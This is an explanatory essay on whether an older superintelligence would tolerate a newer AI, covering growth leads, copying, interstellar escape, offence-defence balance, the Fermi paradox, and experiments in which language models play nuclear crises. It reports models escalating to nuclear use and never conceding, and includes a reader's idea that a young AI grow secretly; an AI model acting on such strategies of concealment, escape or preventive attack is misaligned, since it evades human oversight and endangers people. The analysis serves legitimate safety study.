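Such devices bind only the systems that contain them. A party could build new weapons or a new AI without the restrictions, so Patell and Guest consider forbidding each AI from helping to build a successor without the same restrictions. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and they warn that a method for making an AI's behaviour permanent could preserve bad principles as well as good ones.

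### What each side can understand

Nearly all these remedies require both sides to inspect something, which the older party can do much better. It might understand the newcomer's code completely, while the newcomer might not understand the older party's code even with full access to it. If the older party has 10,000 times as much computing power, the newcomer would need about 27 years to repeat one day of the older party's thinking. The newcomer could therefore fail to notice a trick in anything the older party shows it, just as a weaker AI could in a jointly designed successor.

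The older party could simplify its promise by giving control of the newcomer's region to a small enforcer and supplying a mathematical proof that the enforcer would never attack a newcomer that kept to its limits. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, so a far less intelligent newcomer might be able to check this one. But the proof would cover only the enforcer. Patell and Guest note that a rival would also have to know that there were no powerful systems it hadn't been told about. To rule these out, the newcomer would have to search everything the older party owned, using instruments whose readings the older party might know how to fake.

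Distance might help a little. An older party could promise to keep its machines at least a light year away, and the newcomer could check this by watching for their heat, without understanding any code. But a far more advanced civilisation might be able to hide the heat.

The newcomer may agree even if none of this convinces it, because it would do so badly in a fight. If it expects 0.005 units from fighting and the older party offers it 1 unit, it should accept as long as it thinks the older party is more than 0.5% likely to keep its word.

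## Whether an early lead lasts

A newcomer that would do badly in a fight today might do much better in a century. In *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, 9-tsiak doubts that it could ever catch up, because it assumes that a superintelligence only a few days older would have an invincible advantage. Whether a newcomer can catch up depends on how fast both of them grow and how much room the newcomer has left to expand.

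### What a few days are worth

Suppose two AIs develop in the same way, each doubling its power in a time T, and one starts earlier by a time L. The older AI is then always ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

If each AI's power doubles every year, a three-day lead makes the older AI 0.6% more powerful than the newer one. If each side's chance of winning a fight were proportional to its power, the older AI would win about 50.1% of the time. A ten-year lead at the same growth rate would make the older AI 1,024 times as powerful.

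| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-day lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.006 times | 1.19 times |
| One month | 1.07 times | 8 times |
| One week | 1.35 times | About 8,000 times |
| One day | 8 times | About 2,500 trillion trillion times |

A three-day lead would give a 1,000-fold advantage in power only if power doubled about every seven hours. Physical growth couldn't continue at close to that rate. Even a one-kilogram machine that doubled its mass only once a day would need more material than the Earth contains within 12 weeks.

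Jules, one of the story's readers, expects a new superintelligence to grow exponentially at first, while it makes the easy improvements to its own code and takes control of its surroundings. After that, it could grow not much faster than it could gather resources. Jules thinks the AI's position relative to resources and competitors would then matter far more than which AI came first.

A lead of a few days could therefore be decisive on one planet, if the older AI used it during that first burst of growth. It would give almost no advantage between stars. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a new AI on Earth would be over four years old before it received the first signal from an AI there that was three days older.

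### When a lead widens

The ratio between two sides stays fixed when both grow at the same exponential rate, and increases if the larger side grows faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could pull ahead in this way. An economy that can build AI workers and robots can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate may rise as it expands. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

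Forethought illustrates the idea with this equation, in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k determines how strongly size speeds up growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose the older party starts with 2 units, the newcomer starts with 1, and k is 0.01 with time in years.

| Years | Older party | Newcomer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
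| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation must stop being accurate before year 50, when it makes the older party infinitely large. But it shows how a twofold lead could become overwhelming even if the older party did nothing to the newcomer. Smaller leads take longer to matter. If the older party started only 0.6% ahead, it would be about 6% ahead by the time both had grown tenfold.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would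 give the United States about 70%.

Newcomers could likewise try to outgrow an older party by pooling their resources. In the earlier example, where the older party holds 1,000,000 units and the newcomer 100, this would take more than 10,000 such newcomers. Even a successful bloc might later split. If 51 of 100 equal members could exclude and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer to exclude nobody. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a single government could remove this worry.

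Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that even a single older AI, with no partners to fall out with, could lose its lead without anyone catching up. It argues that minds and states stay united mainly when they face resistance from outside, so a power with no serious rival would split into factions that compete for control of it, as government agencies and branches of an army do now.

The evidence that a superintelligence's goals could change and split it into factions comes from human minds and institutions, and from researchers' failure to design an agent that provably keeps its goals. A superintelligence might still succeed in designing one. Even a split might not save the newcomer, because each faction could still be thousands of times stronger than it. The newcomer would gain most if the factions were evenly matched, since each would then have a reason to compete for its help.

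### How a newcomer can catch up

Those behind can copy discoveries that the leader had to make. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century, partly by adopting existing technology. Forethought also gives examples from AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to answer a question, and even this graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

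Copying technology can make the older party's age almost irrelevant. Suppose the newcomer always knows everything the older party knew a year ago. Its technology is one year behind, whether the older party has existed for ten years or ten million. If better technology makes each machine twice as capable every year, each of the older party's machines can do only twice as much as each of the newcomer's.

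Forethought thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. That would be hard for the United States, where companies compete to sell their technology abroad. Many of the factories and workers needed to make new products are in other countries, so the knowledge of how to make them would have to go there.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying once AIs do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company made up entirely of AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

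This objection is stronger for an older AI than for a country. An AI that makes its own chips and sells nothing has no customers to study its products and no employees to leave for a competitor. A newcomer might still break into its computers, but that would be very difficult for a less capable AI. A newcomer around another star would have even less to copy, since it could learn only from whatever reached it through space.

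The newcomer could also catch up if the older party stops improving. There may be a limit to how much computing anyone can get from a kilogram of matter or a unit of energy. If both improve their technology at the same exponential rate, a newcomer ten years behind reaches that limit ten years after the older party, and their technology is then equal. Another of the story's readers, Naclador, suggests that a young AI should grow as secretly as possible while the older one slows down.

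But a newcomer that matches an older party's technology can still be much weaker. If the older party has 1,000,000 units of resources and the newcomer has 100, the older party is still 10,000 times as large. Forethought warns that a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy is still unclaimed. A country that produced 90% of the world's output when large-scale industry in space became possible might claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and keep them after other countries had matched its technology.

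It's unclear whether the others would let this happen. They would have a reason to interfere before the leader became too strong, and *The Manhattan Trap* argues that they would have time to do so if progress were gradual. They could also start their own AI projects and keep roughly level, so a decisive military advantage would require an extremely rapid leap in capability. This argument assumes that the rivals start with similar strength, as the United States and China do. A newcomer with one data centre could do much less to slow an older AI.

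### Intelligence without industry

A newcomer might overtake the older party in intelligence and still be far behind it in hardware and industry. If the older party has 10,000 times as much hardware, the newcomer needs software 10,000 times as efficient to do the same amount of thinking. That would take about 13 more doublings in efficiency than the older party has made.

An AI with an early lead would still have to turn its ideas into machines. Forethought considers a company that has a monopoly on advanced AI, and so controls nearly all the world's high-quality thinking, but owns few factories. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Even if the company acquired $1 trillion of it, it would need nine doublings, to $512 trillion, to pass the rest of the world. To do this within nine months, before a rival ended its monopoly, it would have to double its capital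 every month.

Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would need nine years. In a later note, Forethought finds faster growth more plausible, because AI software might already have improved rapidly by then. But the company would still need materials, energy and sites, and a government could seize its factories.

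A lead in software is also easier to lose than a lead in industry, because a thief who copies an AI's files has the whole program at once, while someone who steals the plans for a chip factory still has to build the factory. An older party whose main advantage is industrial therefore has less to fear from theft, and if it stole the newcomer's software, it could run that software on far more machines than the newcomer could.

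Factories can also help a weaker party bargain. The forum post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* considers what countries such as Britain and Japan could do if American AI became dominant. It points out that AI needs factories, skilled workers and suppliers to create economic value, and that most of these are outside the United States. Countries that have them might stay economically important without having the best AI. A new AI that owned only its software would depend on others for all three.

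### Room to expand

A civilisation spreading through space can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't expand faster than light. If it spreads at a constant speed, the volume it holds grows with the cube of its age, so its head start matters less as time passes.

Suppose two civilisations expand at the same speed without meeting any obstacle, and one started a million years before the other.

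| Age of the younger civilisation | Volume of the older, relative to the younger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | About 1 billion times |
| 100,000 years | 1,331 times |
| 1 million years | 8 times |
| 10 million years | 1.33 times |

A civilisation that began expanding a million years after another would be almost as large after ten million years, provided the two started far enough apart. At half the speed of light, the older civilisation would have spread 500,000 light years before the younger one began. Our galaxy is only about 100,000 light years across, so if both started here, the older one would have had time to reach every star first. If it had claimed them all, the younger one would have no room to catch up, however fast its ships were.

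Such a newcomer might try to leave for another galaxy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how much energy and material this would take. They imagined a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and eventually build an industry. Most of each probe's mass would be fuel for slowing down at its destination.

| Engine used to slow down | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach |
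|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.13 billion |

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a civilisation would launch the probes with energy from solar collectors around the Sun. Its machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use the power to mine the planet and turn the metal into more collectors, which would power more mining. Even if each batch took five years to process, the machines would take the whole planet apart in 31 years. They would remove most of its mass in the last four years, so someone observing Mercury in year 27 might not realise the machines were so close to finishing.

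Sending two fusion probes to every galaxy within reach would then take six hours of the Sun's energy output. The probes would weigh about 23 billion tonnes in total, less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass.

A newcomer trying to escape needs to reach only one destination. By these figures, launching a single fusion probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years. That is far more than a new AI in a data centre could supply, but an AI that could use a millionth of the Sun's output would have enough in about five seconds.

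Armstrong and Sandberg also discuss whether anyone could catch such a probe. If it left at 99% of the speed of light, a pursuer travelling at almost light speed would need about 99 years to make up a one-year head start, ignoring the expansion of the universe, which makes pursuit harder over very long distances. The probe might be out of reach by the time the dominant group learned which way it had gone. A group could also launch so many probes in different directions that nobody could stop them all.

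The dominant group's best response would be to send police probes first to most of the galaxies anyone could escape to. If probes are so easy to launch, the older party can send them as easily as the newcomer can flee, and it has had more time to do so. Easy space travel therefore helps a newcomer escape from a party that has stayed at home, but makes it harder to escape from one that has already spread.

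The calculation depends on technology nobody has built. If the smallest workable machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion launches would use 11,400 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. A probe moving that fast could explode if it hit a tiny grain of dust. If there were ten times as many large grains between galaxies, it would be difficult to reach anything beyond our nearest group of galaxies.

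### What the weaker side can destroy

A newcomer that never catches up may still do well if it can destroy much of what the older party owns. Whether it can depends on the *offence-defence balance*, or how hard it is to destroy something compared with protecting it.

Luke Perrin, another reader of the story, describes three possibilities. If attack is easy, a weaker AI may be able to destroy nearly everything the stronger one has. If attack is hard, the weaker AI may be able to destroy only its own property. If it can't destroy anything quickly, it can only enjoy what it has until the stronger AI arrives.

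Suppose the older party has 90 units and the newcomer has 10, and that the older party would win a war and take whatever survived. The table shows what the newcomer would get if the two avoided war and split equally what the war would have destroyed.

| What the newcomer could destroy | Older party's holdings after a war | Newcomer's share of a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the older party's holdings and all its own | 0.9 | 49.55 |
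| Only its own holdings | 90 | 5 |
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |

In all three rows, the newcomer would lose the war and have nothing left, yet its share ranges from nearly half to nothing. In the middle row it would have to give up half of what it already owned.

The older party also benefits when attacking is easy, because it can strike before the newcomer has weapons that would survive the strike. For this reason, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* recommends that nuclear-armed middle powers keep their ability to retaliate after an attack. It also suggests that America's allies could demand switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access to AI. They would have to ask early, because their bargaining position weakens as the United States moves ahead.

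The story's readers disagreed about whether technology would favour attack or defence in space. One, moridinamael, argued that attack would probably always be easier, since even humans can build hydrogen bombs on missiles. Another, EGI, replied that a powerful X-ray laser could destroy ordinary missiles from several times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. A defender that powered its lasers with a few per cent of a star's output might be able to stop any spacecraft humans can now envisage.

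Moridinamael answered that a weak attacker could still wear down a perfect defence by making the defender use energy. How well this works depends on how much energy it takes to stop a shot compared with launching one. Suppose the newcomer has a ten-thousandth of the older party's energy and uses all of it to attack. If stopping a shot takes as much energy as launching it, the older party loses 0.01% of its energy. If stopping a shot takes 1,000 times as much, the older party loses 10%, and might prefer to give the newcomer a small territory.

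A star's energy is much harder to destroy than a machine. Perrin points out that most of a star system's resources are stored in the star, and he knows of no way to make it burn up faster. An attacker could smash the solar collectors around it, but Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that the owner could rebuild them in a few decades if a square kilometre of solar panels and some mining machines survived. That delay would hardly matter to a galactic civilisation, but an older AI with all its hardware on Earth could lose everything in that time.

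### Leads between AI developers today

Companies that build AI provide the only measured examples of leads between advanced AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

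*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. An individual model's median time in the lead was about seven weeks, though a company could stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model.

Other developers have followed closely. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and by between four and 14. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

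The open-weight models have been 8 points behind. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of average progress. This is longer than the measured delay of four months, perhaps because the best score rises in jumps when companies release new models.

Whether a few months' lead matters depends on how quickly power grows. By the earlier formula, a seven-month lead gives a 1.5-fold advantage in power if power doubles every year, but a 128-fold advantage if it doubles every month. We can't tell from the index which rate is closer to the truth for superintelligences. It measures how well models do on tests, and a model that scores slightly higher doesn't necessarily control more chips, factories or weapons.

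Conditions in today's AI industry are also unusually good for catching up. AI companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire each other's staff and sell access to their models, which lets competitors study those models. The leader can't legally destroy a rival's data centres. An older superintelligence might share nothing and stop others from buying chips, so a newcomer could find catching up far harder than DeepSeek did.

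The best score has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, but if the leading AI began to improve itself much faster than its rivals could improve, its lead could widen in a way that we could not have predicted from these figures. None of the companies started more than a few years ahead of the others, so we can learn almost nothing from their record about a civilisation with a million-year lead.

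## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

The sky is the main place to look for evidence about civilisations with a million-year lead, and nobody has found one. *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* (Grimaldi, 2026) counts more than 200 searches since 1960, mostly for radio signals, with no confirmed detection. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. Searches for alien probes in our solar system have barely begun.

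No alien civilisation has taken over the Earth. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that we would not be here, with our evolutionary history intact, if one had used the planet for its own purposes.

The absence of visible alien civilisations is surprising because others have had plenty of time to spread across the galaxy. The galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did on Earth, Crawford calculates, other civilisations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years. Spreading across the galaxy might take only 1 to 100 million years, according to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). The conflict between this expectation and what we observe is called the *Fermi paradox*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody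 was.

It is harder to explain why Earth has been left undisturbed than why we have detected no signals. Crawford imagines that one technological species appears in the galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light years away, where our searches could easily miss it. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars, and none settled on Earth.

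### What each policy predicts

An older civilisation that expanded openly would leave visible works, and if it had started in our galaxy long ago, it would probably have reached us. We see no sign of either, which is strong evidence against such a neighbour. This also counts against an older civilisation that ignores newcomers, because it would have no reason to hide its machines from us.

Our survival is evidence against the idea that older civilisations destroy every living planet they can, because Earth has had an observable biosphere for billions of years and they would have had ample opportunity to destroy it. It is weaker evidence against the dark forest argument, in which attackers strike only at those who reveal themselves. Humans have been sending radio signals for only about a century, so an attacker more than about 50 light years away could not yet have received our first signals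 and struck us, even at the speed of light. Fewer than one in ten million of the galaxy's stars are within that distance.

Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection on a cosmic scale may extinguish species that advertise themselves. The survivors would then be quiet, and the sky would look much as it does now. A policy of attacking only new superintelligences would be even harder to rule out, since Earth hasn't yet produced one.

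Under containment, we should expect silence if those doing the containing hide, as they do in the zoo hypothesis and in Alexander's story, but not if they announce the limits they impose.

We would see the same silence, without any policy behind it, if there were no civilisations nearby or if none could do very much. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that the most mundane explanation is the most likely, and that limits on technology could reduce both what aliens build and their motive to explore. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable. If either paper is right, an older civilisation might never have the power over distant newcomers that the arguments about tolerance assume.

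### Whether one rule could cover the galaxy

The zoo hypothesis requires every civilisation to follow the same rule, which the galaxy's first civilisation might have passed on to the rest. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, found in simulations that the first civilisation could have had the galaxy to itself for up to about 300 million years. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, repeated the calculation 10,000 times and found that the longest such period was about 2 billion years.

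Forgan then added distance. If two civilisations appear a time t apart and a distance d apart, and c is the speed of light, he calculates:

H = c²t² − d²

The first civilisation's rule can reach the second before the second is able to receive messages if H is positive, but not if H is negative. Suppose the second civilisation appears 10,000 years after the first and 30,000 light years away. The first civilisation's earliest message then arrives 20,000 years after the second appears, when the second has already developed its own customs.

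In Forgan's simpler model, which placed civilisations at random around a ring of the galaxy, H repeatedly switched between positive and negative. He also used 30 simulated galaxies with more realistic histories of stars and planets. When he made complex life rare, civilisations appeared as much as 300 million years apart, yet the chain from each civilisation to the next still broke at least once in every galaxy. The chain broke far more often when he made complex life more common, even though the gaps shrank to less than a million years.

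This test assumes that each civilisation must pass the rule on to the next. Forgan accepts that a civilisation surviving from the beginning could repair the breaks, but considers this improbable. Light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, so a first civilisation with 300 million years to itself could reach every star long before anyone else appeared. An AI that can copy and repair itself might last that long more easily than a biological species.

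Forgan (2016) counted how many separate groups of civilisations would form in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*. A civilisation joined a group only if it could hear from the group's first member before developing its own technology, and while both still existed. With average lifetimes of 100,000 years, even a crowded galaxy whose civilisations appeared close together in time had about three groups. When they appeared much further apart in time, each civilisation was on its own unless the galaxy had more than 300 civilisations. A single club generally required lifetimes of several million years and gaps between arrivals of a few million years or less.

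In these simulations, the survival of one ancient civilisation was not enough to unite all the others. But civilisations appeared over a much shorter period than in Hair's model, so the first had less time to establish itself.

Division is a bigger obstacle to tolerance than to destruction, because a single hostile group is enough to destroy a newcomer. Forgan adds that if one rule protects Earth, some groups probably imposed it on others by political or military means. Groups that forced others to obey might be no gentler with a new AI.

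### Expanding civilisations

Perhaps older civilisations expand openly but haven't reached us yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control.

Hanson and colleagues start their argument from how early humanity has appeared. If evolution has to pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of doing so within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Their middle estimate is n = 6, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will shine for hundreds or thousands of times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should appear far in the future. If planets around the longest-lived stars are habitable, we could be among the first 1% of civilisations.

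Loud civilisations would explain why humanity appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the history of life on Earth. They estimate the rate at which loud civilisations appear by assuming that our date is a typical one for such a civilisation to appear, and the speed at which these civilisations expand from our not seeing any.

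That last step works because fast civilisations are visible only briefly before they arrive. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At 99% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 10 million years. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if civilisations spread fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

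On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilisations are rare too, unless hardly any of them become loud. The ratio of quiet to loud civilisations would have to exceed 10,000 to one for even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million to one for one to be active now, even if each quiet civilisation lasted a million years.

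If this is right, a new AI on Earth probably has no older neighbour in the galaxy. It could expand for hundreds of millions of years before meeting anyone, and by then it might control many galaxies. The two sides would be much more evenly matched than a galactic civilisation and an AI running in a data centre.

But Hanson and colleagues rule out the zoo hypothesis by assuming that anyone inside a loud civilisation's territory could tell they were there, so their results can't count as evidence against civilisations that hide from us. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a universe in which most regions are full while ours is empty fits poorly with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere. It also notes that astronomers could test the idea by searching distant galaxies.

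*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. If machines usually spread without harvesting energy on a galactic scale, we can infer from an empty-looking sky that conspicuous civilisations are rare, but much less about whether anyone is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes civilisations make might be subtle. In that case, they say, we can no longer infer from the silence how fast civilisations expand, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders in the sky.

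### How likely it is that we are alone

Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors such as the fraction of planets with life and the average time a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is almost zero. But if we let each factor vary over its full range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough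 to make the product tiny.

Using ranges based on current science, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before accounting for the lack of visible aliens. The failure to find signals from nearby stars raises this only to 53%, while the absence of any alien settlement here raises it to 99.6%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises from 38% to between 39% and 85%.

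Most of this comes from uncertainty about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate vary with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They set the middle of the range at one origin of life per habitable planet, which already favours the existence of aliens. Someone who thinks life starts easily could still reject their numbers, but raising that middle value ten-billion-fold made little difference to the result.

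Newer work has also made the lack of signals less puzzling. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) simulates the development of life on planets, including how far away and for how long we could detect a civilisation, and finds that contact is unlikely even under generous assumptions. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that several civilisations could exist and still miss one another if they last between 5,000 and 100,000 years. The silence is hard to explain only if civilisations last much longer than that, as an older civilisation with a lead of millions of years would have to.

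Grimaldi considers the possibility that signals have reached Earth since 1960 and we missed them. We would have a good chance of detecting one now from within a few hundred light years only if we had missed more signals than there are habitable planets in that region. Searches that cover several thousand light years have better prospects, but even they should find only a few. If no signals reached us, the whole galaxy probably produces fewer than one to five per century.

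### Only those who survive can ask

We can't easily infer from our own survival that older civilisations are tolerant, because of a *selection effect*. Civilisations destroyed early never get to consider the question, so any that do will find that their planet has survived, whether others spare nearly every planet or hardly any.

Suppose destroyers reach each living planet once every 100 million years on average. The chance that a planet escapes for 2 billion years is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. Grimaldi uses an estimate of 10 billion potentially habitable planets in the galaxy. If all of them had life, about 20 would still have escaped by luck, and any astronomers on them would see an undisturbed planet, just as we do. They would be wrong to feel safe, since the destroyers would be as likely to arrive in the next million years as in any other million-year period.

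Some philosophers would still count our survival as evidence of tolerance. Under the *self-indication* principle, a hypothesis is more probable if it implies more observers in our position. If destroyers kill 99 of every 100 young civilisations, a peaceful galaxy would contain 100 times as many civilisations in our position, so the principle would multiply the odds of peace by 100. Without the principle, our survival would not change the odds.

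Counting observers can also lead to a false prediction. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* finds that a straightforward use of this reasoning implies we should belong to a civilisation that spans the galaxy. We don't, so either almost no civilisations grow that large or the reasoning is wrong.

### Why silence cannot separate keepers from emptiness

Suppose four possibilities are equally likely before we look at the sky. For each one, the middle column below gives an invented probability that people on a surviving planet would see what we see.

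| Possibility | Chance of seeing what we see | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is nearby | 100% | 35.0% |
| Hidden keepers contain newcomers | 95% | 33.2% |
| Hidden destroyers wait for signals | 90% | 31.5% |
| A neighbour expands openly | 1% | 0.3% |

The absence of visible alien civilisations nearly rules out open expansion but hardly changes the relative odds of the other three possibilities. If we had started out thinking emptiness was 100 times as likely as hidden keepers, we would now think it was about 105 times as likely. More searches of the same kind would not help much, because keepers who can hide from one telescope can probably hide from the next.

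The same reasoning applies to the 99.6% figure. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the silence is weaker evidence that we are alone if aliens might be systematically undetectable. If the chance of that is 10%, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy falls to about 91%. If the chance is 50%, the probability falls to about 68%. If aliens would certainly be undetectable, the silence does not change the original 52%.

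Whether to believe in keepers therefore depends mainly on how plausible they were to begin with. Crawford thinks that either the zoo hypothesis may answer Fermi's question or there may be almost no other civilisations. He leans towards the second because he sees no reason for many civilisations to follow the same rules. Forgan's simulations support that doubt when there are many civilisations, but they are weak evidence against a single older AI that reached the whole galaxy first.

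Crawford also suggests looking for alien debris, which keepers might be unable to hide. Civilisations that mine asteroids or abandon large structures would produce a great deal of it. Starlight would push the smallest pieces, specks of unusual alloy about a thousandth of a millimetre across, out into interstellar space. Some could have drifted into our solar system and settled in the Moon's soil, even if everyone nearby had agreed to avoid Earth.

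If planets with rich life but no technology turned out to be common, someone might be concealing the civilisations that arose on them, but it could equally mean that life rarely develops technology. Alien debris on the Moon would be much better evidence that other civilisations had existed, though we still wouldn't know whether they had died out, gone into hiding or lost a war with an older one.

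## How present AI systems treat rivals in experiments

Astronomers have no older civilisation to study, but researchers can put present AI systems into conflicts and record what they do. These experiments use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human text and follow written instructions.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, each player declared what it meant to do and chose what it would actually do, from a list of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

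In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons against military targets. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent stepped back only 25% of the time.

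Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions taken.

These results look bad for a newcomer that hopes to negotiate, but the game's rules favoured escalation. A side gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, so a player that conceded would usually lose territory. The briefings also warned players that backing down would be disastrous. A model that follows its instructions in such a game has little reason to concede.

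Two of Payne's scenarios cast one state as a rising challenger and the other as a declining power. In all of these games, he found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted, much as the preventive-war model predicts. But the rules he describes did not make the challenger stronger over time, and Claude, playing the challenger, cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. At most six of the 21 games used these scenarios. These games show that models can recognise and repeat the case for preventive war, but they are weak evidence that a model would reach that conclusion if the prompt did not suggest it.

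GPT-5.2 seemed the most restrained of the three until it faced a deadline. It lost all its games against other models when there was no time limit, and won 75% when there was one. Without a limit, its most aggressive act in a typical game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a limit, it typically went at least as far as threatening cities. A fast-growing newcomer gives an older party a similar deadline, because after some date an attack will no longer succeed. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

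His two states were also fairly evenly matched. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Either could devastate the other, which is very unlike an older party facing an AI in a single data centre.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests a model in a scenario where two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one has nuclear weapons. The scenario starts after nine rounds of rising tension, and the model chooses the armed country's move in the tenth and last. If that country launches, it destroys the other and wins, with no possibility of retaliation.

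*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested nine AI models. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Some recommended the strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. The power gap between the two countries was the same in both languages, so it can't explain the models' choices by itself. The game also ends after the tenth round, so the weaker country can't catch up later. The experiment can therefore test whether a model will destroy a helpless rival to win, but not whether it will do so out of fear that the rival will catch up.

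### When one player can take everything

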